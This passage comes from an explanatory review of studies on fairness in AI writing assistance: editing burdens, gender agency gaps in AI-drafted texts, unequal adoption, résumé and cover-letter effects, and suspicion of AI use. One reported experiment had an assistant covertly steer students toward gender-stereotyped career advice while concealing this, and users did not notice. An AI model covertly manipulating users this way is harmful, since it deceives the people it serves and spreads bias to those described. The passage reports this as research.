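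Baumler and colleagues planned to test whether people from marginalised groups who want their identity to show must edit AI drafts more. For race and ethnicity, they could compare only 10 non-Hispanic white participants with 23 Hispanic or non-white participants who wanted this part of their identity to show. On one measure of style, the AI drafts were closer to the white participants' own writing (*d* = 1.08), which would leave them less to fix. On another, the drafts were closer to the other group's writing (*d* = 0.54). Both differences were statistically significant, so at least one measure must be misleading in samples this small. The study therefore does not settle whether the amount of editing needed differs by race. For gender, with 55 women and 26 men in the sample, the only difference the researchers reported was that men more often wanted their gender to show.

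### Assertive suggestions and gender

A larger experiment tested whether an assistant's style suits one gender better than another. Kadoma and colleagues asked 738 American adults to write an email requesting a promotion. Some wrote alone, and the others saw either assertive or hesitant suggestions from GPT-4. Because earlier research describes men's speech in Western workplaces as more assertive, the team expected women and people of other minoritised genders to feel more included by the hesitant assistant, at least compared with men.

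Men and the other participants were about equally likely to agree that an assistant "was made for people like me": about 68% and 69% for the assertive assistant, and 65% and 63% for the hesitant one. Gender also made no significant difference to how long people took or how much of the AI's text they used.

The assertive assistant wrote 55% of the typical email, compared with 45% for the hesitant one. People also felt less in control when they used it. About 48% of men and 49% of other participants felt a lot or a great deal of control over the writing process, compared with 61% of each group with the hesitant assistant.

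The absence of a gender difference is only moderately informative. By the earlier formula for unequal effects, an experiment with 489 people in the two AI conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The researchers also didn't measure how assertive each participant normally was, so they couldn't tell whose style the suggestions matched.

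In an analysis they hadn't planned, Kadoma and colleagues found that feeling included was more strongly linked to feeling in control and owning the text among women and other minoritised genders than among men. In their model, when half of an email came from the AI, each extra point of inclusion on a five-point scale went with 0.47 more points of control and ownership for these participants and 0.27 more for men. This may mean that women and other minoritised genders lose more when an assistant feels foreign to them. But the researchers didn't manage to change how included people felt, so feeling in control and owning the text may instead make people feel included, or a general liking for the tool may explain both.

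### African American English and the wish to be anonymous

Dialect speakers can face a more basic problem, because a tool may treat their normal words as mistakes. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, grammar checkers and chatbots. Participants described restoring slang that autocorrect had changed, and one expected it to suggest "flake" for "fleek". Several said that software marked their names, or other names common among Black Americans, as spelling errors. One said the technology "wasn't built for us".

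All three forms of quality-of-service harm appear in these accounts. The study had no comparison group, and its participants were mostly young, educated people recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media. The interviews describe the extra work but don't measure how much more of it Black users do. To measure that, researchers could ask speakers of African American English and of standard American English to write messages to a friend, then count the keystrokes each group uses to undo corrections.

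Teaching a model African American English wouldn't satisfy everyone. The researchers asked participants to write gossip as if texting their best friend, then asked ChatGPT to continue it in the same voice. One participant gave the result an "A for effort". Another compared it to films from the 1970s and called the imitation "almost disrespectful". She objected both to its mistakes, which a newer model might avoid, and to a machine repeating her community's language back to her. Other participants wanted tools that could write in the dialect.

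Many also valued help sounding professional. One said Grammarly makes a person sound more intelligent and "like an American person, or like a Caucasian person", though she rejected the idea that American and white mean the same thing. Another thought an assistant could help people get a first chance with employers.

Baumler and colleagues found a similar split even in personal writing. White participants were mostly neutral about whether their race or ethnicity came across. Non-white participants varied more, with some wanting it to show and others wanting it masked. A generic draft saves work for people who want to hide their background but creates work for those who want to express it. An average over both groups could show no extra burden even if everyone who wanted their background to show had to work harder. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask people what they want readers to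 notice before measuring how much editing it takes.

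## Checking how an assistant makes people describe women and men

People who want their background to show can edit an AI draft until it does, but a job applicant can't edit a reference that a former manager writes with an assistant's help. If assistants lead people to describe women and men differently, the harm falls on the person described, who didn't use the assistant and may never see the text. For references, appraisals and career advice, researchers therefore have to compare texts about women with texts about men, whoever wrote them.

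### The agency gap

Most of this research looks at agentic and communal language. Agentic language describes someone as driven and independent, who speaks assertively, influences others and starts things. Communal language describes someone as warm and cooperative, who helps others, accepts direction and maintains relationships. Both are compliments, but *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which readers generally saw candidates as more hirable when the language about them was agentic.

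Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, used a classifier to label every sentence in a text as agentic or communal. A text's agency score is the share of its sentences that are agentic. The agency gap is the mean score of texts about men minus the mean score of texts about women:

$$\Delta = \bar{a}_{\text{men}} - \bar{a}_{\text{women}}$$

A positive gap means that texts about men are more agentic. The score is the share of sentences that are agentic, so adding other kinds of sentences can lower it. If six of a letter's ten sentences are agentic, it scores 0.6. Adding two sentences about the person's kindness lowers the score to 0.5, although every achievement is still there.

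Wan and colleagues did the best-known early test of reference letters written by AI. They gave ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, biographies adapted from Wikipedia, in versions that differed only in the person's name and gender. Both models wrote letters that were significantly more agentic for men. Given the same biography, ChatGPT described a woman as "able to collaborate well with others" and a man as "unafraid to speak his mind".

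The researchers picked that pair as an illustration, and the typical difference was much smaller. They collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT, enough to make even a small gap highly statistically significant. If half the letters were about men, their test result corresponds to a *d* of about 0.27.

They also concluded that the models amplified gender bias in sentences they invented, which the biography didn't support. Their figures don't show this for agency. Invented sentences in ChatGPT's letters about women were less agentic than the letters as a whole, but the test of whether invented sentences about men were more agentic gave *p* = 1.00, which implies that they were less agentic too. ChatGPT may simply have padded letters about both women and men with pleasantries.

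Human referees also seem to write somewhat differently about women and men. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They removed names and replaced every explicitly male word with a female one, then trained classifiers to guess the applicant's gender. The best classifier reached an average F1 score of 0.577, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. When the researchers masked the most revealing words and retrained the classifier, it still scored 0.55.

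The letters contained faint signs of gender, some of which may have had nothing to do with prejudice. "Delightful" and "wonderful" pointed to women, while "military" and "combat" pointed to men. It is questionable for a referee to call only women delightful, but a referee who mentions an applicant's army service is reporting a fact. The researchers had no data on who got a place, so the study can't show whether any of these words affected the outcome.

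### Students with a biased assistant

Hossain and colleagues tested whether an assistant's bias ends up in what people write. They asked 123 students, mostly in their final year, to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. Each student saw one of four biographies, in either a male or a female version that differed only in name and pronouns.

Some students wrote alone. The others had to consult Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, at least three times. For one group, a system prompt (instructions that the user doesn't see) instructed the model to rely on the graduate's experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes. For another, it instructed the model to steer men towards stereotypically male jobs and women towards stereotypically female ones, without admitting it.

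| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays about men / women | 20 / 20 | 21 / 20 | 19 / 23 |
| Agency score, essays about men | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.723 |
| Agency score, essays about women | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.481 |
| Agency gap | 0.117 | 0.032 | 0.242 |
| Recommended job matched the gender stereotype | 45% | 39% | 71% |

The gap was widest with the biased assistant, almost entirely because essays about women scored lower. Their average score was 0.151 lower than without AI, while the average for essays about men was only 0.027 lower. Checking only whether an assistant exaggerates men's drive would miss the drop for women.

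With about 20 essays in each cell, the gaps are imprecise. The reported averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval for each comparison. The gap was 0.210 larger with the biased assistant than with the neutral one (0.08 to 0.34), which is strong evidence that the instructions mattered. Compared with the gap without AI, the biased assistant's gap was 0.125 larger (−0.02 to 0.27) and the neutral assistant's was 0.085 smaller (−0.06 to 0.23), but both intervals include zero. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may reduce stereotyping, but this experiment is too small to show whether it does.

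The students reproduced much of the model's bias. When Llama wrote 800 essays by itself under each prompt, the gap was 0.019 with the neutral prompt and 0.343 with the biased one, a difference of 0.324. The difference between the two groups of students was 0.210, about two-thirds as large.

The job recommendations changed too. The researchers called a job stereotyped if one gender held more than 60% of such jobs in the United States. Students with the biased assistant recommended a stereotypically female job in 70% of essays about women, compared with 15% for those with the neutral assistant. Students with the neutral assistant recommended male-dominated jobs to about 60% of both women and men. Their advice treated the two alike but wasn't balanced, and it may overlook careers such as teaching or nursing for everyone.

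None of the students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions. They also rated its influence on their recommendations slightly lower than students with the neutral assistant did. In the experiments with slanted suggestions on political issues, few people noticed the bias either.

### Jennifer and John

Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) used a slanted assistant for the opposite purpose in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*. The 672 Americans they recruited online read the résumés of "Jennifer" and "John", two equally qualified graduates applying for a financial analyst job. The participants then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory.

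An autocomplete tool based on GPT-4o suggested short phrases. The suggestions about John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group of participants saw phrases about competence, such as "confident in financial analysis", another saw phrases about warmth, and a third saw neutral ones. Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but didn't have to accept any. They accepted 73% of the suggestions about Jennifer.

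The suggested phrases changed the evaluations as intended. Competence-oriented phrases raised the share of competence words by 3 percentage points, about five words in a typical evaluation. Participants then chose whom to hire, recommended a salary for each candidate and said which one they would enjoy working with.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Neutral | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
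| Jennifer's average salary | $64,132 | $64,174 | $64,446 |
| John's average salary | $65,116 | $64,845 | $64,802 |
| Salary gap | $984 | $671 | $356 |
| Would hire Jennifer | 41.5% | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Would enjoy working with Jennifer more | about 67% | about 71% | about 57% |

The salary gap shrank by almost two-thirds with the competence-oriented suggestions and was no longer statistically significant. But testing each group separately is misleading in this kind of comparison. The gap was $628 smaller than with neutral suggestions, and the reported test results imply a standard error of about $450 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. A summary from the University of Chicago, where the researchers work, nonetheless reported that the competence-oriented suggestions "eliminated the salary gap".

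Two details add to the doubt. Half of the $628 came from lower offers to John, although the suggestions about him were the same in every group. The gap was also smaller with the warmth-oriented suggestions, which should have left it unchanged or widened it. The effect on hiring was weaker still, because the three percentages in the table are statistically indistinguishable.

The fall in the share who would enjoy working with Jennifer is better established (*p* = .038 against neutral suggestions). Liu and colleagues see it as possible backlash, in which people sometimes penalise women for seeming assertive. A simpler explanation may be that participants liked Jennifer less because the assistant suggested that she was hard to get on with. The assistant matched the tone of the participant's sentence, so when someone began a criticism, it offered a negative phrase. In the competence condition,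 these phrases included "less approachable in group settings" and "takes charge too much". In the neutral condition they were milder, such as "a bit of a perfectionist".

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because no participants saw the same phrases about John. If saying that John "takes charge too much" reduced his appeal as much as it did Jennifer's, there would be no backlash against women in particular. Even with these suggestions, most participants preferred Jennifer as a colleague.

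Jennifer's evaluators also made the decision themselves. A reference usually goes to somebody else, who hasn't seen the suggestions and may compare it with a dozen others. Neither this experiment nor the one with students shows how such a reader would react to the changed wording.

### Unbiased suggestions and resistant writers

An earlier study, *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023), found no evidence that gender bias transferred from a model to people's writing. In it, 231 students reviewed business plans in German, some without a language model and others with whole sentences suggested by versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Gender bias in the reviews didn't differ significantly between the groups.

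This is weak evidence that people resist a biased assistant, because the researchers found no significant bias in the suggestions. Inside the version of GPT-2 they had trained on student reviews, words about careers were much closer to male names than to female ones. But that bias never appeared in the text it suggested, perhaps because the online participants were reviewing a business plan about ski instruction rather than describing a woman or a man.

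The measure could also miss stereotypes. For each word *w*, it compares how often the word appears near male terms and near female ones:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{male})}{P(w \mid \text{female})}$$

The researchers then averaged these scores over each review. If a review linked "leader" to men and "helper" to women, the two scores would have opposite signs and could average to zero. With only 40 to 50 people in each online group, the study also had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

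Baumler and Daumé (2024) provide better evidence of resistance in *When Stereotypes GTG*. They had 414 people continue short stories on a phone, and most participants saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on a phone keyboard. The opening might mention a doctor, a new president or a detective's partner without giving their gender. In each story, the model suggested either only a man or only a woman. The table shows the share of women among characters whose gender the story made clear, converted from the study's ratios.

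| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |

Participants wrote more male characters than female ones in every experimental condition, even when the model suggested only women. Baumler and Daumé therefore warn against relying on unbiased models to produce unbiased writing. Participants were also more likely to reject a suggested word that would make the detective or the president a woman than one that would make the character a man.

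Still, single-word suggestions of a woman tripled the share of female doctors and detectives and raised the share of female presidents almost fivefold. Suggestions of a man had no significant effect, but nearly all the characters were already men, so these suggestions could change little. Both kinds of suggestion moved the share of female detectives about a third of the way towards what the model proposed, from 13% towards 100% or 0%. The doctor and the president don't show this symmetry, and only 74 people wrote without suggestions, so these fractions are rough.

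Whether the result counts as biased also depends on the share of women it is compared with. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model suggesting women half the time would lead people to write 25.5% of their detectives as women. That is far below half but very close to the 26.3% of American detectives who were women in 2023.

Participants resisted some suggested personality traits more than they resisted a suggested gender. When the model suggested a threatening president, people rarely wrote one. When it suggested a threatening woman, they wrote more stories about a benevolent woman, accepting the suggested gender but not the threat. This matters for references, where the writer already knows the person's gender and the assistant can influence only the description. In some of the stories, writing with suggestions also led people to portray women more positively than men but with less agency.

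### When an assistant widens the gap

Both the suggestions and the writer's habits decide the direction of the effect. As with the Japanese and American employees' emails, the text moves towards the assistant's style in proportion to the weight *r* of the suggestions. If *H* is the agency gap in what a person writes alone and *S* the gap in the suggestions, the resulting gap is roughly

$$G = (1-r)H + rS$$

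The assistant widens the gap if *S* is larger than *H* and narrows it if *S* is smaller. A biased assistant can therefore still help if it is less biased than the person using it. If *r* is 0.65 and the assistant has a gap of 0.08, a manager whose own gap is 0.117, like that of the students without AI, would end up with 0.093. A manager with a gap of 0.03 would end up with 0.063, about twice the original gap.

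The students' results fit this pattern. The gap in their essays shrank with the neutral assistant, whose own gap was smaller than theirs, and grew with the biased assistant, whose gap was larger. The German study fits too, since the suggestions had no measurable bias for the students to copy.

The weight *r* varies between people and between suggestions. In the story experiment, people who said their friends considered women more competent than men were more willing to accept a female detective, while the participant's own gender made no significant difference. People with only elementary English overrode suggestions the least, so an assistant's bias may affect their writing most. If people generally accept stereotypical suggestions more readily, an assistant biased toward stereotypes will widen the gap more easily than one equally biased against them will close it.

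For an ordinary reference, the most important unknown is *S*, because researchers deliberately biased the assistants that had the clearest effects. The ChatGPT of 2023 favoured men slightly without being told to. Llama 3.3 had a gap of only 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero, but its prompt included an instruction to avoid stereotypes, which a busy manager is unlikely to add. A more realistic test would give current models the same rough notes about an employee, once as "Jennifer" and once as "John", and simply ask for a reference. Managers would then edit the drafts, and employers who hadn't seen the notes would decide whom to interview.

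## Finding out who uses the tools and whose writing improves most

AI can't change a reference letter that a manager writes without it. Its effect on a whole group's writing depends on what share of the group uses it and how much it helps each user. Even if a tool narrows the gap between two groups' users, it can widen the gap between the groups as a whole if the group that was already ahead uses it more.

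### Who uses the tools

American women are now almost as likely as men to use chatbots, but they use them less often. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots. In 2024 the figures were 39% and 28%, though a change in the question makes the size of the rise uncertain. Daily use is still more common among men (27%) than women (20%). Among people with jobs, 40% of men and 35% of women use chatbots for work.

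Men also report being more familiar with chatbots and more confident using them. In the same survey, 48% of men and 38% of women said they had heard a lot about chatbots, and 22% of men and 15% of women felt very or extremely confident using them. But people become familiar with a tool by using it, so we can't tell from these figures whether the familiarity or the use came first.

Unfamiliarity was already a barrier to using tools such as translation and predictive text before ChatGPT was released, according to a survey of 519 Americans that Stanford HAI described in 2022. Hancock's team recruited participants on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, so the survey missed people who rarely go online, and unfamiliarity probably holds these people back most.

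An Italian survey reported in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) suggests that familiarity with language technologies explains only part of the gender gap in generative AI use. Women's odds of using generative AI were 60% lower than men's. Experience with other language technologies was the strongest positive predictor of use, and each extra point on the experience scale multiplied the odds by 1.86. But among people with the same experience, women were less likely than men to use generative AI, by 5.0 percentage points at ages 18 to 34 and by 17.3 points at ages 65 and over.

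Differences in qualifications don't seem to explain the gap at work either. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found a 4.1-point gap across 35 European countries. The gap grew slightly when the researchers compared women and men with similar education and experience, and it was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. The gap may be closing, though. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) cites an earlier household survey in which 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI, a much wider gap than Pew found in 2026.

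Age makes a bigger difference than gender. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. In 2023 the shares were 33% and 4%. The gap has grown from 29 to 42 percentage points, although young adults are now about three times as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, down from about eight times.

Teaching people to use chatbots might not close this gap. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users of all ages why they don't use chatbots. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use them.

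Use also rises steeply with income and education. Bailey's *Who Benefits From AI?* (2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 77% of adults in households with an income of at least $150,000 had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households with less than $25,000. The share was 75% among people with a bachelor's degree and 33% among people who hadn't finished high school. These figures seem to come from data that the bureau collected in June 2025 and, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, released in April 2026. The Phoenix Center's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* analysed responses from 7,209 adults in the bureau's June 2025 survey and found that use rose with education and income and fell with age.

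All these surveys cover AI or chatbots in general, and someone who uses a chatbot daily may never ask it to write anything. Scientific papers give more direct evidence about writing. In them, the people with more to gain use AI more. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimated from telltale words that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where English isn't the main native language had AI help, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. The true difference may be smaller, because *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) points out that native speakers may be better at removing a model's unusual wording, which would hide some of their use.

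### The education experiment

To measure how much each user benefits, researchers have to give the same tool to both groups. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* did this with 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45. People in the less educated group had finished secondary school and had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. People in the more educated group had completed more than half.

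Each participant answered an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a café. They had to diagnose the problem from a short report and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 on the same screen. GPT-5 mini marked the replies against a fixed scheme. The writing score covered spelling and grammar, clarity, organisation and tone. Two students also marked a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9.

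Access to the assistant raised the writing score by 1.201 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.820 in the more educated group. This shrank the gap between the groups from 0.503 to 0.122 standard deviations, about a quarter of its original size. The 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, so AI may have closed the gap completely or by only a little under half.

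The assistant improved the substance of the replies as well as the prose. The share of participants who identified the cause of the problem rose from 50% to 84% among the less educated and from 65% to 88% among the more educated.

Outside the experiment, not everyone has an assistant on their screen. The less educated gain more from access, so the gap between the two groups narrows across the whole population if the less educated use assistants at more than 68% of the more educated group's rate (0.820 ÷ 1.201). The table applies the experiment's effects to different rates of use.

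| Rates of use | Less educated | More educated | Writing gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Everybody has access | 100% | 100% | 0.12 |
| Participants' own use of AI before the experiment | 68% | 77% | 0.32 |
| US adults without a high school diploma and with a bachelor's degree | 33% | 75% | 0.72 |

The last row shows that a realistic difference in use can outweigh a much larger benefit per user. It isn't an estimate for the United States, because all the Argentinians had finished secondary school, and a person who used AI once in two months didn't necessarily use it for their emails.

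After the task, everybody answered questions about the same business problem without AI. The more educated group led by 0.300 standard deviations among people who had never had the assistant and by 0.200 among those who had. The difference between these gaps was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI brought the two groups' emails much closer together, but there is little evidence that it narrowed the gap in what they could do without it.

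### Real help or a full scale

Less educated participants may have gained more because their replies had more faults for the assistant to fix. But, as with the confidence ratings in the British study, a group with lower scores can also appear to catch up because the scale has a maximum. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. If *q* is the quality of a person's unaided text and *e* is the improvement from AI, a scale that stops at 100 records

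$$\text{score} = \min(100,\; q + e)$$

If scores are capped at 100 and AI improves two texts by 20 points each, a writer who starts at 70 rises to 90, but one who starts at 90 rises only to 100. The gap appears to halve, although both writers received the same help.

Researchers can check for a ceiling by counting how many people reach the top of the scale. Among participants with AI in the Argentinian experiment, about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored at least 9.75 out of 10 overall. Most people still had room to improve, so a ceiling is unlikely to explain most of the catching up. But it probably hides a little of the remaining gap, because a larger share of the more educated group was at the top.

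Another check is to use a measure with no maximum. An independent researcher had a language model compare the replies in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A reply's rating can keep rising as long as it is preferred to other highly rated replies. AI still narrowed the gap significantly. This method would fail if the task were so easy that both replies were faultless, so researchers also need a task that remains difficult with AI.

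Neither check shows whether the assistant improved people's writing or replaced it. Among participants who used the assistant, 64% of final replies contained text copied in full from it, and less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to copy this way. More educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions and more often combined its text with their own. The less educated group therefore caught up partly because people in both groups submitted the same model's prose.

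### More papers, but not clearly more influence

There is no maximum number of papers, so a ceiling can't explain why some scientists increase their output more than others. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They used a detector to find each author's first abstract with signs of AI. They then compared the change in the author's output after that abstract with the change for similar authors who showed no such signs.

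Authors who adopted AI increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. For adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increases were 43.0%, 89.3% and 88.9%. For those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases were smaller, ranging from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. This is consistent with AI saving more work for people who write in a second language, although an author's name and institution are only a rough guide to their first language.

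The size of these increases is doubtful. The more papers an author posts in a year, the more chances the detector has to flag one, so the apparent date of adoption will often fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption and productivity may be linked in this way. The comparison also depends on whether the increases are measured as percentages or as numbers of papers. If one group wrote two papers a year and the other four, increases of 89% and 46% would both amount to about 1.8 extra papers.

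A larger percentage increase doesn't necessarily close the gap in output, either. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* cites a study of computer science by Kwon and Yang (2025), which found that publications grew after ChatGPT but the gap between native and non-native speakers did not close. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found that the gap between countries was clearest among authors who had barely increased their use of AI and smaller among those who had increased it more. Both results can hold, because a gap can narrow among heavy users without closing overall.

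There is much less evidence that non-native speakers have gained influence. Kusumegi and colleagues studied which works the adopters cited, not how often others cited the adopters. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) followed authors in the social and behavioural sciences and found that they published much more, but that the standing of the journals they published in changed only slightly on average. Output rose most among early-career researchers and authors from countries whose languages are distant from English.

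*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but the citation figures don't separate native from non-native English speakers. Some of that evidence also concerns AI as a research method, not as a writing aid. Clearer English may make a paper easier to read, but *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) notes that better writing doesn't necessarily bring more citations.

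### Better résumés and more hires

Researchers can measure whether writing help gets job seekers hired. van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, ran an experiment with 480,948 people who joined an online job platform in June and July 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, had a grammar and style checker that underlined errors in their profile, which served as their résumé, and suggested corrections. Unlike a chatbot, it could not write the résumé for them.

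The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who had written something in their profiles and whose profiles the platform approved. In their first month, 3.3% of those with the tool found work, compared with 3.1% of those without it, a relative increase of 8% (95% interval 3% to 13%). The tool improved spelling most among the worst spellers and had no effect on the better half of spellers.

| Country | Words spelled correctly, without tool | Change with tool, in percentage points | Hired without tool | Hired with tool |
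|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK, Canada or Australia | 98.4% | −0.1 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Elsewhere | 96.0% | +0.1 | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The tool seems to have improved spelling more among people outside the four English-speaking countries, though the evidence for a difference is modest (*p* ≈ .07). Their chance of being hired rose by 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for people in the English-speaking countries, but in relative terms their gain was slightly larger, at about 8% compared with 7%. The 95% interval for the difference in percentage points runs from −0.25 to 0.56, so even this very large experiment can't show which group's hiring improved more.

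Van Inwegen and colleagues found no sign that the tool led employers to hire weaker workers by hiding their faults. The private ratings that employers gave after each job were almost identical, averaging 8.84 out of 10 in both groups. The researchers concluded that good writing mainly helps employers understand what an applicant can do, and that helping people write better therefore does employers no harm.

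The ratings only weakly support this conclusion. If the tool raised hiring by 8%, only about one hired worker in fourteen owed the job to it, so even if these extra workers were poor, they would lower the average rating only slightly. The researchers calculate that the ratings make it unlikely that the extra workers were a full standard deviation worse than the others, but a smaller drop in quality could easily go unnoticed.

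### When every letter is well written

Helping every applicant also has a different effect from helping only some. Before chatbots, tailoring a letter to a job took time, and applicants who could do the job well had more reason to spend it. A tailored letter was therefore what economists call a signal, a choice that reveals ability because able people find it easier or more worthwhile to make. When software tailors every letter in seconds, a tailored letter no longer reveals ability in this way.

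In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where most prices were between $30 and $250. Before chatbots became common, a cover letter that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

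The researchers then used the earlier data to simulate the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a letter they couldn't show they were worth it. The simulation assumes that letters lose all their value and nothing else changes, so it describes an extreme case, not what has happened in hiring so far.

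In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5.8 million applications from eight months to measure the effects of Freelancer.com's own letter-writing tool, introduced in April 2023. Only people who paid for certain memberships, from $8.95 a month, could use the tool. Access to it led them to write more tailored letters, and those whose earlier letters had been more generic improved most. The evidence that access brought them more replies from employers was weak.

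Meanwhile, the link between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer replied weakened by 52%. The advantage of a more tailored letter shrank at every level of tailoring, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the drop. For letters written without the platform's tool, the link still weakened by 36%. Some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT instead, which the researchers couldn't see, but people who wrote good letters themselves probably lost some of the credit for them too.

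Employers turned to applicants' past work instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and a reply rose by 22%, which Cui and colleagues suggest may favour established workers over newcomers. A simple model shows why. Suppose an employer estimates ability from the average *m* for applicants of that kind, the letter *L* and the work record *R*, and gives each a weight *w* according to how reliable it is:

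$$\hat{a} = \frac{w_m m + w_L L + w_R R}{w_m + w_L + w_R}$$

In an invented example, able newcomers lose most when letters stop being informative, and weak newcomers gain. The average worker scores 50, and each estimate gives equal weight to that average, the worker's letter and any record. An able worker whose letter and record both suggest 80 gets an estimate of 70, which falls to 65 without the information from the letter. An equally able newcomer, with no record, falls from 65 to 50. A weak newcomer whose letter would have suggested 20 rises from 35 to 50.

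This is consistent with the résumé experiment, in which every participant was a newcomer and half had the tool, which helped them. The newcomers were competing with established workers, and employers had no reason to trust a well-written résumé less. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected later technology to "ruin" writing as a signal.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or the total number of people hired after the tool arrived. But different people could still have got the jobs, and neither study of cover letters reports whether women, older workers or non-native speakers lost more.

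In the model, such a difference could arise when a newcomer's letter no longer counts. The employer then relies on the average, *m*, and may use a different *m* for each country, age group or gender, which economists call statistical discrimination. If a group's average is low, or the employer wrongly believes it is, an able newcomer from that group would lose more than an equally able newcomer from another group.

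The same thing could happen in science. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among papers with them. They warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the author's reputation and institution. Scholars at little-known universities who use AI to overcome the language barrier could then lose some of what they gained.

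## Testing who is suspected of using AI and who is penalised for it

Once editors and employers can no longer judge people by their prose, they may start to ask whether the writer used AI. AI suspicion is the belief, right or wrong, that a writer did. An AI penalty is a worse judgement or decision that results from actual, disclosed or suspected use of AI. Kadoma and colleagues tested for perceptual harm, the unequal treatment of groups that appear to use AI, by measuring suspicion, judged quality and willingness to hire.

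### Three experiments with fictional freelancers

Kadoma and colleagues showed American adults profiles of freelance marketing writers, each with a name, a photograph and a press release. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them to sound more like AI, using rarer words and wordier sentences. In one, "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". Each participant saw two profiles from each of two groups of writers, one with a text edited to sound more like AI and one without. They said whether they thought AI had generated each text, judged its quality and rated how willing they were to hire the writer from 0 to 100.

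| Experiment | Participants | Texts that readers thought AI had probably or definitely generated | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% | .037 |
| Race | 334 | White 40.2%, Black 37.2% | .405 |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian 42.0%, White American 35.1% | .029 |

Readers suspected men more than women when the text was AI-like, but about equally when it was in the normal style. The researchers suggest this is because readers think of men as keener on technology. A similar stereotype may explain the result for East Asian freelancers, or readers may have assumed that someone with a name like Jun Liu needed help with English.

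The nationality difference was no longer significant (*p* = .261) when the researchers added writing style to their statistical model. This doesn't mean that style explains the difference, because both groups had equal numbers of AI-like texts. The result may have changed because the larger model also let the nationality gap vary between the two styles. With the default settings of most statistical software, the nationality result from such a model describes the gap in only one style, so it is less precise. The gap showed no sign of varying (*p* = .807), so there is still weak evidence that readers suspect East Asian writers more.

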